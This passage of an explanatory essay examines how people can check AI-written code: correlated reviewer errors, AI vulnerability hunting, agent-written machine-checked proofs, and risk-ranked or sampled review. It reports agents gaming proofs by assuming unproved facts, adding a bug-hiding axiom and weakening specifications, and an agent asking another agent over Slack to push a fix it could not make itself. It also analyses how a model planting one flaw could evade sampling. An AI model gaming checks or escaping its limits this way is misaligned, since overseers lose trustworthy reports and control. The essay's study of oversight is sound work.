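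This may help explain a result from *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company. Those who used AI for reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. But people who were already struggling may have been quicker to try it, so the survey can't show that AI review saves no time.

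### Shared blind spots

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of defects. If they miss them independently, only 4% get past both. If they miss exactly the same ones, 20% get past both and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, if each misses a share $q$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$q^2 + \rho\, q(1-q).$$

With $q$ at 20%, a correlation of 0.25 doubles the share that gets through, from 4% to 8%, and a correlation of 0.5 triples it, to 12%.

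An AI reviewer that resembles the code's author is likely to miss the same defects. Agents often check their own code before submitting it, so many of the remaining defects are ones the agent missed. A second copy of the same model may misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way, then find that the code matches its reading.

Models tend to make the same mistakes when they write code. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of the 27 programmers. They ran 48 agent-written programs on a million inputs, and at least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 115. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or hard to implement. A majority vote among three programs still reduced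 the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs' errors had been independent. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

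Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. That study mostly used multiple-choice questions, not code.

There is less evidence about reviewing, and it is mixed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. This was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. A cheaper model from another developer did no better than Opus 4.6 did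 at reviewing its own work.

In CRBugBench, combining reviews by three different models caught no more bugs than combining three reviews by one model. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol caught 57.3% of the bugs, three reviews by that model caught 60.8%, and reviews by three different models caught 59.8%. Both combinations cost about three and a half times as much as a single review. The code changes in the benchmark date back as far as 2015, so people wrote many of them, and the test doesn't measure how well a model reviews its own code.

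People may complement an AI reviewer better than a second AI does. If the best agent's misses in CRBugBench had been unrelated to people's, both would have missed about 14% of the bugs. In fact, both missed 17.9%, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.17. This estimate is rough because the bugs that people caught and the bugs they missed came from different changes. People were also relatively better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and agents at spotting severe bugs.

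### What it costs to search existing code

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to everyone. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* how they used it to search open-source projects for vulnerabilities. The model first ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate agents then each searched a different file, running the program to check suspected vulnerabilities. A final agent discarded trivial reports.

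They ran this process a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old vulnerability. The same money would buy less than five days from a human auditor at $4,200 a day. The run that found the old vulnerability cost under $50, but the total is the fairer price because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video program that researchers had already fuzzed heavily, cost about $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities. Neither price includes the cost of having people check the results.

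It is less clear how much of this success was due to the new model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic was also giving away up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

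The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned it with several AI tools. The AI model Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more than the earlier tools had. This is a hard test, since curl is among the most heavily audited programs and may have few flaws left. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding vulnerabilities is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, which saves people's time.

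AI agents, like human auditors, spend most of their effort understanding the code. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 200 runs in which agents looked for inputs that would crash programs with known vulnerabilities. The researchers measured effort in tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for. The agents used 43.1% of the tokens to find and understand the relevant code, and another 17.3% to work out what might go wrong in it.

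Spending more did not reliably produce better results. Two of the agents used the same underlying model, but one succeeded at all ten tasks for a total of $8.58, or $0.86 per success, while the other succeeded at five for $49.34, or $9.87 per success. The more expensive agent simply cut off older parts of its history, and Lu and colleagues suspect that it therefore had to repeat earlier analysis. Each agent attempted each task only once, so luck may account for some of the difference. Still, with costs this far apart, a single price for finding a vulnerability with AI would not be very informative.

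### From a finding to a fix

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for using the model defensively. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by late May. The table tracks the findings that the model rated high or critical.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
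| Real | 1,587 |
| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The last two rows include some findings that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked to receive reports immediately.

Over 90% of the checked findings were real, compared with fewer than a quarter in Tencent's sample of static-analysis warnings. False alarms therefore added only about 10% to the time spent checking per real vulnerability. The remaining work was reproducing each vulnerability, seeing whether someone had already fixed it, writing a report and repairing the code.

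At the same rates, the 6,202 findings would include nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. If this work took three days per vulnerability, which is only an assumption, it would take one person about 49 years. Serious vulnerabilities took two weeks to fix on average, although that is probably elapsed time rather than continuous work.

Many of the maintainers who have to fix the bugs are volunteers. Anthropic says that maintainers were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and that some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. The company pays security firms to check its findings first, which spares maintainers most of the false reports, but they still have to deal with the real ones.

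The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of how few vulnerabilities had been fixed, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust. Anthropic replies that the low number of fixes came early in the 90 days maintainers normally get before details become public, and that it may have missed some fixes. It also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later confirm it had the finding when it said it did.

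The backlog remained five months into the project, when the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck found that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer, and it counted 202 as fixed.

In the notes to its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) explains that it lowered several totals in November after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates. The dashboard's rate of real findings includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decided not to fix. A rate of 90% therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten reports lead to a useful repair.

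Companies that use AI on their own code can fix vulnerabilities faster. Anthropic reports that customers of its Claude Security tool fixed over 2,100 in three weeks. By comparison, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, as quoted by Coopersmith (2026), listed 1,596 reported vulnerabilities of all severities in open-source projects on 22 May, of which 97 had been fixed. The tool can suggest patches for either kind of project, but a company's staff know their own code and can accept a patch without first contacting a stranger. The company's own customers still have to test and install the new version. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

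## How much cheaper does AI make machine-checked proof?

Someone has to check whether an AI agent's vulnerability report or proposed change is correct. If the agent supplies a machine-checked proof, a program can do much of that checking. In 2026, several small teams relied on such programs to let agents write proofs on a scale that had once taken specialists years.

### Why nobody has to read the proof

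Nobody has to read a proof that an agent writes in a proof assistant such as Rocq or Lean, because a small program checks every step, whether a mathematician or a model wrote it. The same is true of seL4's proof. An agent can guess and fail many times without doing harm, as long as people rely only on the attempt that passes. SPARK and Dafny also check proofs automatically, but their users have to trust much larger solvers.

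In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. They deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas (smaller theorems used to prove larger ones) in Iris's core. The model had to write new proofs without access to the internet or the project's history. When the proof checker, Rocq, rejected an attempt, the model received the error and what it still had to prove, and could retry up to 30 times. It proved every lemma, 79% of them at the first attempt, in about 380 hours of model time.

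The model may have seen the original proofs in training, although Kan and colleagues say that the model's proofs differed from them except in trivial cases. A bigger limitation is that people had written all the statements. Experts had already divided the theory into pieces that took the model about five minutes each on average. A team verifying a new program has to find its own pieces first.

### An operating system in 102 days

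In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) had to find most of the pieces themselves when they verified xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, runs on several processor cores at once, and includes a file system that must survive power cuts.

Their main theorem describes what a user sees. If someone types `echo hello world`, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few permitted error messages. For this to hold, the kernel has to load programs correctly, keep their memory separate and handle interrupts whenever they occur. The theorem also covers several other commands and combinations of them. It applies to the compiled machine code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. It doesn't guarantee that any output will appear, or that secrets can't leak from one program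 to another.

The work took 102 days, including the time to build the proof framework. The development has 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated about 330,000 of them and AI agents wrote the rest, which is about 190 lines for each line of the kernel, although a fifth of the agents' lines concern user programs. The development is long partly because the agents spelled out steps that a human author would leave to automatic search, which made the proofs faster to check. Reading the agents' lines at 300 an hour would take more than two years of full-time work.

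The surviving session records contain 6,058 prompts from the two researchers, with a median length of 13 words. The true number of prompts is higher, because about 9% of the records no longer exist. In most of the surviving prompts, the researchers simply told an agent to finish the proof of a particular function. They paid less than $3,000 for AI subscriptions and also paid to rent several computers.

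The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in the text-search program `grep`. For example, xv6 counts each file's names but didn't check for overflow. After enough new names the count turned negative, and deleting one then crashed the kernel. Another bug had stayed hidden because people had tested xv6 only on an emulator, which turned on a memory setting by default that hardware following the official specification leaves off.

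Kaashoek and Zeldovich also recorded the effort of repairing the proof after changes to xv6. Even a small edit moves addresses throughout the machine code, which breaks many proofs. They updated the kernel 26 times. Among the 25 updates they could measure, the median took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the slowest took 12.2 hours, partly because a new check in the code had changed the specification. On seL4, re-proving a small optimisation took people two or three days. But most of the repair work on xv6 was mechanical, so 35 minutes is a poor guide to the effort of proving a new feature. Strengthening a specification that many other proofs relied on was the slowest part of the project.

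### An effort ratio below 1

The researchers don't report their hours. They spent at most 204 person-days, assuming both worked full time on all 102 days, weekends included. That is about 10 person-months at 20 working days a month.

The effort of writing xv6 is also an estimate. The basic version of the COCOMO cost model, from Boehm's 1981 textbook, estimates that writing $L$ thousand lines takes $2.4\,L^{1.05}$ person-months for simple software and $3.6\,L^{1.2}$ for software closely tied to its hardware. For xv6's 6.657 thousand lines, that is about 18 and 35 person-months.

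| How the writing effort is estimated | Person-months of writing | Ratio of proof to writing |
|---|---|---|
| COCOMO, simple software | 18 | 0.6 |
| seL4's effort per line | 20 | 0.5 |
| COCOMO, software tied to hardware | 35 | 0.3 |
| AI agent, at the payment module's pace | 0.08 | about 130 |

COCOMO's estimates include ordinary testing, so the ratios would be somewhat higher if compared with design and writing alone. Even so, the first three are far below the ratio of 9.3 for seL4's correctness proof and tools. At the xv6 rate, a proof of the hypothetical 5,000-line payment module would take under 8 person-months instead of 79.

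The comparison with seL4 is loose, however. seL4's team proved that the code matches a full specification of the kernel, and later that programs can't read each other's secrets. The xv6 proof covers several cores, frequent interrupts and a disk that writes directly to memory, none of which seL4's original proof had to handle. Kaashoek co-wrote xv6, and both researchers had worked on verified file systems for years. They could also build on Iris and an existing mathematical model of the processor, while seL4's team had to develop many of its own tools. xv6 was also a working system that had been used in teaching for years, so many of its bugs had probably been fixed before the project began, while seL4's team was still changing its design during the proof.

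AI has greatly reduced the effort of proof, but it has reduced the effort of writing code even more. The last row of the table matters most to a team whose agents write the code. For example, an agent wrote the first version of *SafeJIT*, the verified JavaScript engine, in under two hours. Agents working under one researcher then needed about ten working days, roughly 40 times as long, to reach a complete initial version with a proof that it never crashes.

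### What smaller programs cost

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports an even larger reduction in effort. Philipp supervised agents that wrote and verified security software in SPARK, including encryption methods and programs for secure communication. The agents wrote all but 1,800 of the 77,700 lines, and SPARK's tools proved 49,280 proof obligations, such as that a particular array access stays within bounds. Philipp estimates that supervising this work took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable verification by hand.

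That estimate depends on a single comparison. A junior developer had spent about six weeks, or 240 hours, on a similar version of FrodoKEM, an encryption method meant to resist quantum computers. Philipp spent about six hours supervising the agents' version, which gives a factor of 40. Including his reviews and his time preparing instructions for the agents lowers it to about 20. Both times include writing the code as well as proving it, so the factor doesn't measure the saving on proof alone. The FrodoKEM proof guarantees only that the program has no run-time errors, not that it encrypts correctly. Most proofs in the collection have the same limit, although the tools proved full correctness for some simpler methods. FrodoKEM, another encryption method and a prototype of the remote-login protocol SSH together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI fees.

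In *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026), the programmer writes only a specification. An AI model writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and Dafny checks the proof. GPT 6 Astra took several days to produce Djinnlang's own compiler from a 4,088-line specification, writing 4,715 lines of code and 31,823 lines of proof. At list prices this would have cost about $1,950, or 41 cents per line of code.

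The price varies greatly between models. For three smaller programs, GPT 6 Astra took 33 minutes and $47 at list prices, while Claude Fable 5.1 took 21 hours and $1,026. Both produced correct proofs, but Astra's program took 48 seconds to solve a set of hard Sudoku puzzles and Fable's took 0.13 seconds. The specification had no speed requirement, so a very slow program could still satisfy it. About two-thirds of Fable's cost went to making its programs faster.

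The xv6 agents processed about 174 billion tokens, roughly 125 times as many as Djinnlang's compiler took. At the same list price per token, they would have cost about $240,000 rather than $3,000. This estimate is crude because prices differ between models and AI companies charge less for text that a model has recently read. Still, a company that pays by usage might spend as much on the AI as on the two experts, whose 10 person-months would cost about $170,000 at $200,000 per person-year.

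### Where agents need experts

Other results are less encouraging. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 to prove a theorem from seL4 that experts had proved in three steps. Both models failed, even after several rounds of error messages. They misused a proof command specific to projects like seL4 or relied on lemmas that don't exist. These models are now old, and they had to answer in text instead of working as agents inside the project.

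The researchers' own system combines a small model, trained on existing proofs, with automatic search. It proved up to 77.6% of the seL4 theorems in a benchmark. When experts worked with it, their proof-writing effort fell by 79.8% on average, or about a factor of five, which is a large reduction but much smaller than Philipp's.

Larger tasks are still harder. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes CoCo-Prover, a system that solved every task in two benchmarks of single functions. On Vero, whose tasks come from whole software repositories, CoCo-Prover solved 60.5%, and no other system in the comparison did better.

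The xv6 project shows that experts contribute to large proofs by choosing useful concepts. Agents were bad at this, though they were good at proving clear statements. When they specified the file system, they described the contents of individual disk blocks, which made the specifications too long and fragile to work with. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them define files and directories first, after which the agents could finish the proofs.

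Several times, an agent added lemmas for days without getting closer to its goal. The researchers then discarded the work and started again with more precise instructions, and three parts of the project took three attempts. They admit that they hadn't fully understood those problems at first. On another occasion, an agent spent two days revising a faulty design. Two other agents then reviewed the design about ten times within a few hours, and the original agent completed the proof in another two hours. A team without this experience might not recognise when to stop an agent, so its effort ratio could be well above 0.6.

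### How agents weaken the check

A proof assistant rejects false steps, but it usually lets users assume things without proof. In Philipp's first project, an agent couldn't prove some obligations, so it used a SPARK command that makes the prover assume a fact, and then reported success. Philipp noticed during a review and banned the command for this purpose. In later work the agent excluded many pieces of code from proof, which had much the same effect. He couldn't ban that automatically, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof.

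Agents did similar things on xv6. One had to verify a function that creates files and didn't notice that the function contained a bug. The agent changed the kernel's code and added an *axiom*, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof, which hid the bug. Early in the project, agents also weakened specifications to make proofs easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich responded by putting specifications and proofs in separate files and telling agents which files not to change.

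Simple programs can block many of these shortcuts. Kan and colleagues' system rejects any edit that adds an axiom or leaves a proof unfinished, and checks that no lemma has disappeared or changed. Henniger and colleagues generate the required statements afresh before each check and verify that they appear word for word in the model's answer. Rocq can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the main xv6 theorem depends on only three, none of them about xv6 itself.

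These checks don't show whether the theorem is worth proving. At one point, the agents had proved that xv6's file system survives crashes, but the theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it didn't cover files that were on the disk when the power failed. An agent had noted this assumption in a long design document, which the researchers hadn't read in full. They found out only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

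### Who checks the specification?

A person would have to understand 4,627 lines of the project's definitions to know what the main xv6 theorem means. About 1,600 of these specify what may appear on the screen, and nearly all the rest describe the memory and devices. The theorem also depends on 21,212 lines from an official model of the processor. At 300 lines an hour, the project's own definitions would take about 15 hours to read, compared with 22 for the kernel. The difference is modest, but projects that verify other programs for the same machine can reuse most of the definitions.

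Kaashoek and Zeldovich also ran 77 small test programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies between the results and what their model allowed. Many were harmless, but the model's disk always handled requests in order and the emulator's disk sometimes didn't, so the researchers had to correct the model and then repair the proof. The proof work also exposed a mistake in the official processor model, which could restore a memory mapping that another core had just deleted.

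Philipp's SSH program passed every proof despite containing a mistake, because the specification left out a requirement. SSH derives its encryption keys by combining several values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of them, and no proof obligation covered the order. The program still connected to OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, but the first encrypted message came out wrong. In FrodoKEM, the agent wrote an encoding step that was right only for the smallest version, and the official test values for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

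In both cases, the evidence came from people who had no part in the agent's misunderstanding. New software often has no official test values or established alternative to compare it with, so its developers have to look for mistakes in the specification itself.

A different AI model can help find unrealistic assumptions in a proof. After SafeJIT's proof had passed, its researcher asked an agent running on another model to look for them, and it found two within minutes. The description of the computer left out that a processor may keep running old instructions after a program has replaced them, and it assumed that memory addresses never exceed a certain size. Once the description was more realistic, the old proofs failed, and the failures showed which code needed fixing. This is only one case, and the agent may have missed other unrealistic assumptions.

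Djinnlang takes a more systematic approach. For every function, the model must prove that the specification allows exactly one output for each valid input. If $q(x, o)$ means that output $o$ is acceptable for input $x$, it has to show that

$$q(x, o_1) \text{ and } q(x, o_2) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad o_1 = o_2,$$

and also that some acceptable output exists. Heiser's example of a weak sorting specification, which requires only an ascending list of the right length, would fail this test. While Henniger and colleagues were drafting the compiler's specification, obligations that the model couldn't prove led them to four mistakes in it.

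This requirement wouldn't stop Alice's transfer of −100 dollars. If the rule is that the payer's balance falls by the amount and the receiver's rises by it, the transfer has exactly one possible result, in which Alice steals 100 dollars from the receiver. Djinnlang's designers encourage programmers to state their intentions in several ways, because the proof will fail if the statements conflict. If the bank adds a rule that a payment must never increase the payer's balance, no result can satisfy both rules for a negative amount, so Djinnlang would reject the specification. An AI reviewer might suggest the extra rule, but someone at the bank has to confirm that the bank wants it.

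## How can people oversee more code than they can check line by line?

Most AI-written code comes without a proof of correctness. Suppose a company's agents write a million lines of such code a month. At the rates in the SWE-chat study, this would cost up to $27,000 in AI fees and take about 12 person-months of users' time if they leave nearly everything to the agents. Checking all the code would take more effort than that, even if only one person reads each line.

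| Check on a million lines | Person-months | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One reader at 300 lines an hour | 22 | $370,000 |
| Fagan inspection by four people, before repairs | 390 | $6.5 million |
| Human-written proof at seL4's cost per line | 31,000 | $362 million |

The first two rows assume $200,000 per person-year and 152 working hours a month, which allows for holidays. Fagan's total of 90 to 100 hours per 1,000 lines, which includes the opening briefing, repairs and final checks, would raise the second row to between 590 and 660 person-months. The last row includes writing the code. Based on the estimate in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, an experienced team might do the work for $127 million. But if the lines formed one program whose parts all depended on each other, and effort grew with the square of its size, the cost would be about $42 billion.

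Each level also leaves some defects undetected. Inspectors at Lucent found 12 defects per 1,000 lines, and AgileConnection estimates at least 50 in new code, so a million lines might contain 12,000 to 50,000. If a single reader catches half, 6,000 to 25,000 remain. An inspection that catches two-thirds leaves 4,000 to 17,000. A proof would rule out departures from the specification but would not catch mistakes in the specification itself.

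### Reading the riskiest changes

A company that can't read every code change can start with those most likely to do harm. Judging by the growth figures in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), Meta's developers each produce about three times as much code as a year earlier. Meta trained a model to predict which changes will cause a failure in a live service. In the paper's example, the model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause failures.

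If readers notice half the flaws in what they read, reading a random tenth of the changes catches 5% of the dangerous ones, while reading the flagged tenth catches 30%. A full inspection of the flagged tenth might catch 40%. For a million lines a month, that would take 39 person-months, compared with 390 to inspect everything. But nobody reads the other 90% of changes, which contain 40% of the dangerous ones.

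Meta uses the model in a system called RADAR, which approves some changes without any human review. For changes that an AI agent writes from a standard set of instructions, RADAR works as follows:

1. It checks the record of those instructions over the past 60 days. They must have caused no failures and few reversals.
2. It compares the risk score with a limit. Only the safest 20% of changes qualify, or the safest 50% if the instructions have a good record.
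3. An AI reviewer reads the change and must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that it is safe. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person.
4. RADAR waits before accepting the change, so that a person can still reject it.

Meta's RADAR has reviewed 535,290 code changes and accepted 331,720. Developers later reversed the accepted changes a third as often as other changes, and the accepted changes caused failures a fiftieth as often. Because RADAR selects changes that look safe, these figures don't show that it reviews as well as people do. Meta's experts examined the failures and judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is better evidence, although experts judging their own company's system may be lenient. In one part of the system, Meta also raised the share of changes that could qualify from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues saw no loss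 of safety but don't report the earlier rates, so readers can't check this.

Ranking by risk works less well against an attacker, who can make a dangerous change look routine. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) describes an attack on XZ Utils, a compression library that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend on. The attacker gradually won the trust of its volunteer maintainers, hid malicious code in test files and activated it through small edits to the build scripts. Meta's AI reviewer treats added tests as a sign of safety. Other rules in RADAR exclude certain files, but the people who write such rules have to anticipate where an attacker will hide code.

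### Reading a random sample

Random sampling gives every change some chance of a human reading, however harmless it looks. If people read a fraction $f$ of changes, and a reader catches a flaw with probability $d$, they catch any given flawed change with probability $fd$. The chance that they catch at least one of $k$ flawed changes is

$$1-(1-fd)^k.$$

The table assumes that they read 10% of changes. The last column uses the 21% detection rate for the flaw that let employees buy a negative number of days in the holiday program.

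| Flawed changes | Chance of catching at least one, $d$ = 50% | Chance of catching at least one, $d$ = 21% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 35% |
| 100 | 99% | 88% |

Sampling measures common faults well. Suppose the million lines arrive as 2,000 changes of 500 lines each, and one change in ten has a certain fault. Reading 200 changes takes 2.2 person-months. About 20 of the 200 will have the fault, and readers who catch half will find about 10. After correcting for the half they missed, the company estimates that 10% of all changes have the fault. In 19 samples out of 20, its estimate would fall between roughly 4% and 16%. The precision depends on the number of changes read, so a sample of 200 would give about the same precision for 20,000 changes.

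The correction requires an estimate of $d$. One way to get it is to plant known flaws and count how many the readers find. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes a similar test, in which Anthropic's security staff try to get malicious changes past its AI reviewers. The result applies only to flaws that resemble the planted ones, and a real attacker may use a different kind.

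A reader who checks only a sample of changes will probably miss a single serious flaw, and with $d$ at 50%, would miss it half the time even after reading every change. Sampling can still deter a person who fears dismissal, since with a 10% sample, somebody who submits one malicious change a month has a 46% chance of being caught within a year. For an AI model, one discovery could matter more, because the company can then examine everything that copies of the model have written. If the model put flaws in 1% of the 2,000 changes, a 10% sample would have a 64% chance of revealing at least one. A model that inserted only one flaw, when it mattered most, would have a 95% chance of escaping detection.

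Companies can combine risk ranking with random sampling and still catch only slightly fewer dangerous changes. In Meta's example, spending all the reading time on the flagged tenth catches 30% of dangerous changes. Moving a tenth of that time to a random sample of the rest lowers the figure to about 27%. The company then learns something about the changes its model did not flag, and an attacker can no longer be sure that nobody will read them.

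### Containing the code that nobody reads

A company can also limit the damage from flaws it doesn't detect. In a 2026 article on seL4, Heiser describes a payment terminal built on LionsOS, in which the network driver, file system and other parts run as separate programs. seL4 lets each program use only the memory, devices and connections it has permission to use. The terminal's developers took its graphics driver from Linux without rewriting it or proving it correct, and put it in a virtual machine. A flaw in the driver might spoil the display, but it would not let the driver access payment data in memory it has no permission to use.

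seL4 now has 10,000 to 12,000 lines. At its original cost per line, proving and building a core of that size would cost about $4 million once, plus re-proving after changes, compared with $362 million a month for proving everything. seL4 itself is free. Most successful products built on it, however, needed its creators' help or several graduates of Heiser's university. Virtual machines also slow a system down.

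At the 2021 DEF CON conference, the US defence research agency DARPA invited hackers to take over a drone running seL4, and nobody succeeded. However, seL4's proofs leave out hardware faults and timing leaks, and in March 2026 they still covered only one processor core. A proof of the variant for systems with strict deadlines was due in 2027.

Even perfect isolation can't stop a program from misusing access it needs. The bank's transfer function must be able to change balances, so isolating it would not prevent Alice's transfer of −100 dollars. Code with that much access belongs in the small part that people check fully. If an application gives most of its code access to valuable data, there may be little left to isolate.

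AI agents need similar limits while they write code. Anthropic runs coding agents on remote machines that can connect only to approved addresses. One of its agents, which investigates failures, may read logs, write documents and post in company channels, but it can't change the running software. After a model upgrade, it used the messaging service Slack to ask an agent that could write code to push a fix. A human review stopped the fix. Clinton concludes that people setting an agent's limits have to consider the other agents it can reach. This is hard in a large organisation, where a chain of harmless-looking requests can lead to an agent with far more power.

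### Asking for evidence that is easy to check

Reviewers spend much of their time working out why code should be correct. The code's author can instead supply the reason in a form that a program can check. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, proves that discovering true statements about a program is harder in general than checking statements that someone supplies.

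Suppose a bank's program pays a list of employees one at a time. To prove that it never creates money, a checker needs the statement "after each payment, the total of all balances is the same as at the start". Finding a useful statement like this can take a lot of trial and error. Once the author has written it, the checker only has to confirm that it is true at the start and that any single payment keeps it true.

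The evidence can be much simpler than a full proof. An agent that fixes a bug can supply a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. A transfer function can record both balances before and after each payment, and a few lines of separate code can reject any payment that increases the payer's balance. That check would stop Alice when she tried to steal, even if everyone had missed the flaw. It would also interrupt the service if the rule were wrong.

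AI agents can now do much of the work of producing proofs, so producing evidence mainly takes computer time. People still have to decide whether the evidence supports the right claim. The author's explanation can help them, but an agent can write a convincing explanation of faulty code as easily as one of correct code. Companies therefore need evidence that a program can check and reject if it is wrong.

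Evidence about where code came from is easier to produce but weaker. In the SolarWinds attack, about 18,000 organisations downloaded malicious updates that had valid signatures, because the attackers had broken into the system that built them. Enyedi proposes a stronger scheme in which agents assemble software from modules that people have already certified. Each module would have a signed record of its origin and an explicit description of what it needs and guarantees. One review could then serve every program that uses the module. The scheme is untested, and Enyedi lists certifying enough modules and combining them safely as unsolved problems.

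### Is it easier to evaluate work than to produce it?

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, face a broader version of this problem. Many hope to hand research to AI systems and check the results. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) defended this plan, which was then OpenAI's, partly by arguing that evaluating work is easier than generating it. He pointed to the large class of mathematical problems whose solutions are easy to check but apparently hard to find. He also argued that people can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and that companies can judge employees' work in far less time than the work takes.

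His most detailed example is academic review. A paper for the NeurIPS conference typically takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. That rate is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Reviewing committees can also agree about a paper because both missed the same error.

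Everyday code review resembles this example. Reading the invented payment module carefully once takes about 1% of the effort of writing it by hand, and is enough to form a useful opinion of its quality. Finding every serious flaw would take far more effort.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks Leike's principle depends on which problems people have in mind. Solutions to problems in the class NP are easy to check by definition, but outside NP, checking a solution can be harder than finding one. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. Wentworth thinks software security is similar, because a checker has to consider every input, including those an attacker chooses. He adds that reviewing a paper seems easy only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every error.

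Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replies that the same standard applies to authors, since few could write a paper without any errors either. A meaningful chance of catching bad work may be enough for delegation. A reviewer who can't tell whether a program stops can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. It is hard to tell whether code contains a vulnerability, but it is usually easy to confirm one after a person or an AI system points it out.

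Vulnerability records support Christiano on this last point. Over 90% of the checked findings in Project Glasswing were real, and people needed only 45 minutes to confirm each of two bugs that Specula had found. Software is also an unusually favourable case, because anyone who doubts a vulnerability can run the attack. Wentworth objects that people wouldn't notice flaws that are too hard to recognise, so the lack of known examples proves little. This objection is fair but applies less to flaws that attackers later use, since the damage makes them visible.

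The same records support Wentworth's point about showing that no flaws remain. OpenVPN's inverted comparison is easy to understand once explained, but it survived almost four years and one professional audit. An AI reviewer that reports no further flaws may have found them all, or it may be unable to find the rest.

seL4 seems to support him even more strongly, since the proof took 9.3 times as much effort as building the kernel. But the kernel that the developers had built before the proof was not correct, since it had at least 160 defects. The effort of writing *correct* software includes whatever work gives the author good reason to think it is correct. If the author passes those reasons on, the checker doesn't have to rediscover them. In Wentworth's example, the author could show that a counter falls by one on each pass and that the program stops at zero. A short program could check that.

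Christiano's suggestion to send doubtful work back is therefore safest when the check is reliable. Suppose a reviewer misses half of all flaws, and an agent responds to each rejection with a new version that has a different flaw. The chance that the reviewer accepts a flawed version is 50% on the first attempt and 87.5% within three. A sound proof checker rejects every false proof, however many the agent submits.

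Leike himself doubted that evaluation is always easier when the author may be hostile. If reviewers suspect that code will attack the computer it runs on, they can't run it to see what happens, and rewriting it might take less work than finding the hidden flaw. AI has made rewriting more practical. An agent could rewrite the payment module in about half the time one careful reading takes. But the company would need an agent it trusts, and trusted models may be less capable than the one under suspicion.

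### How Anthropic checks code that builds AI

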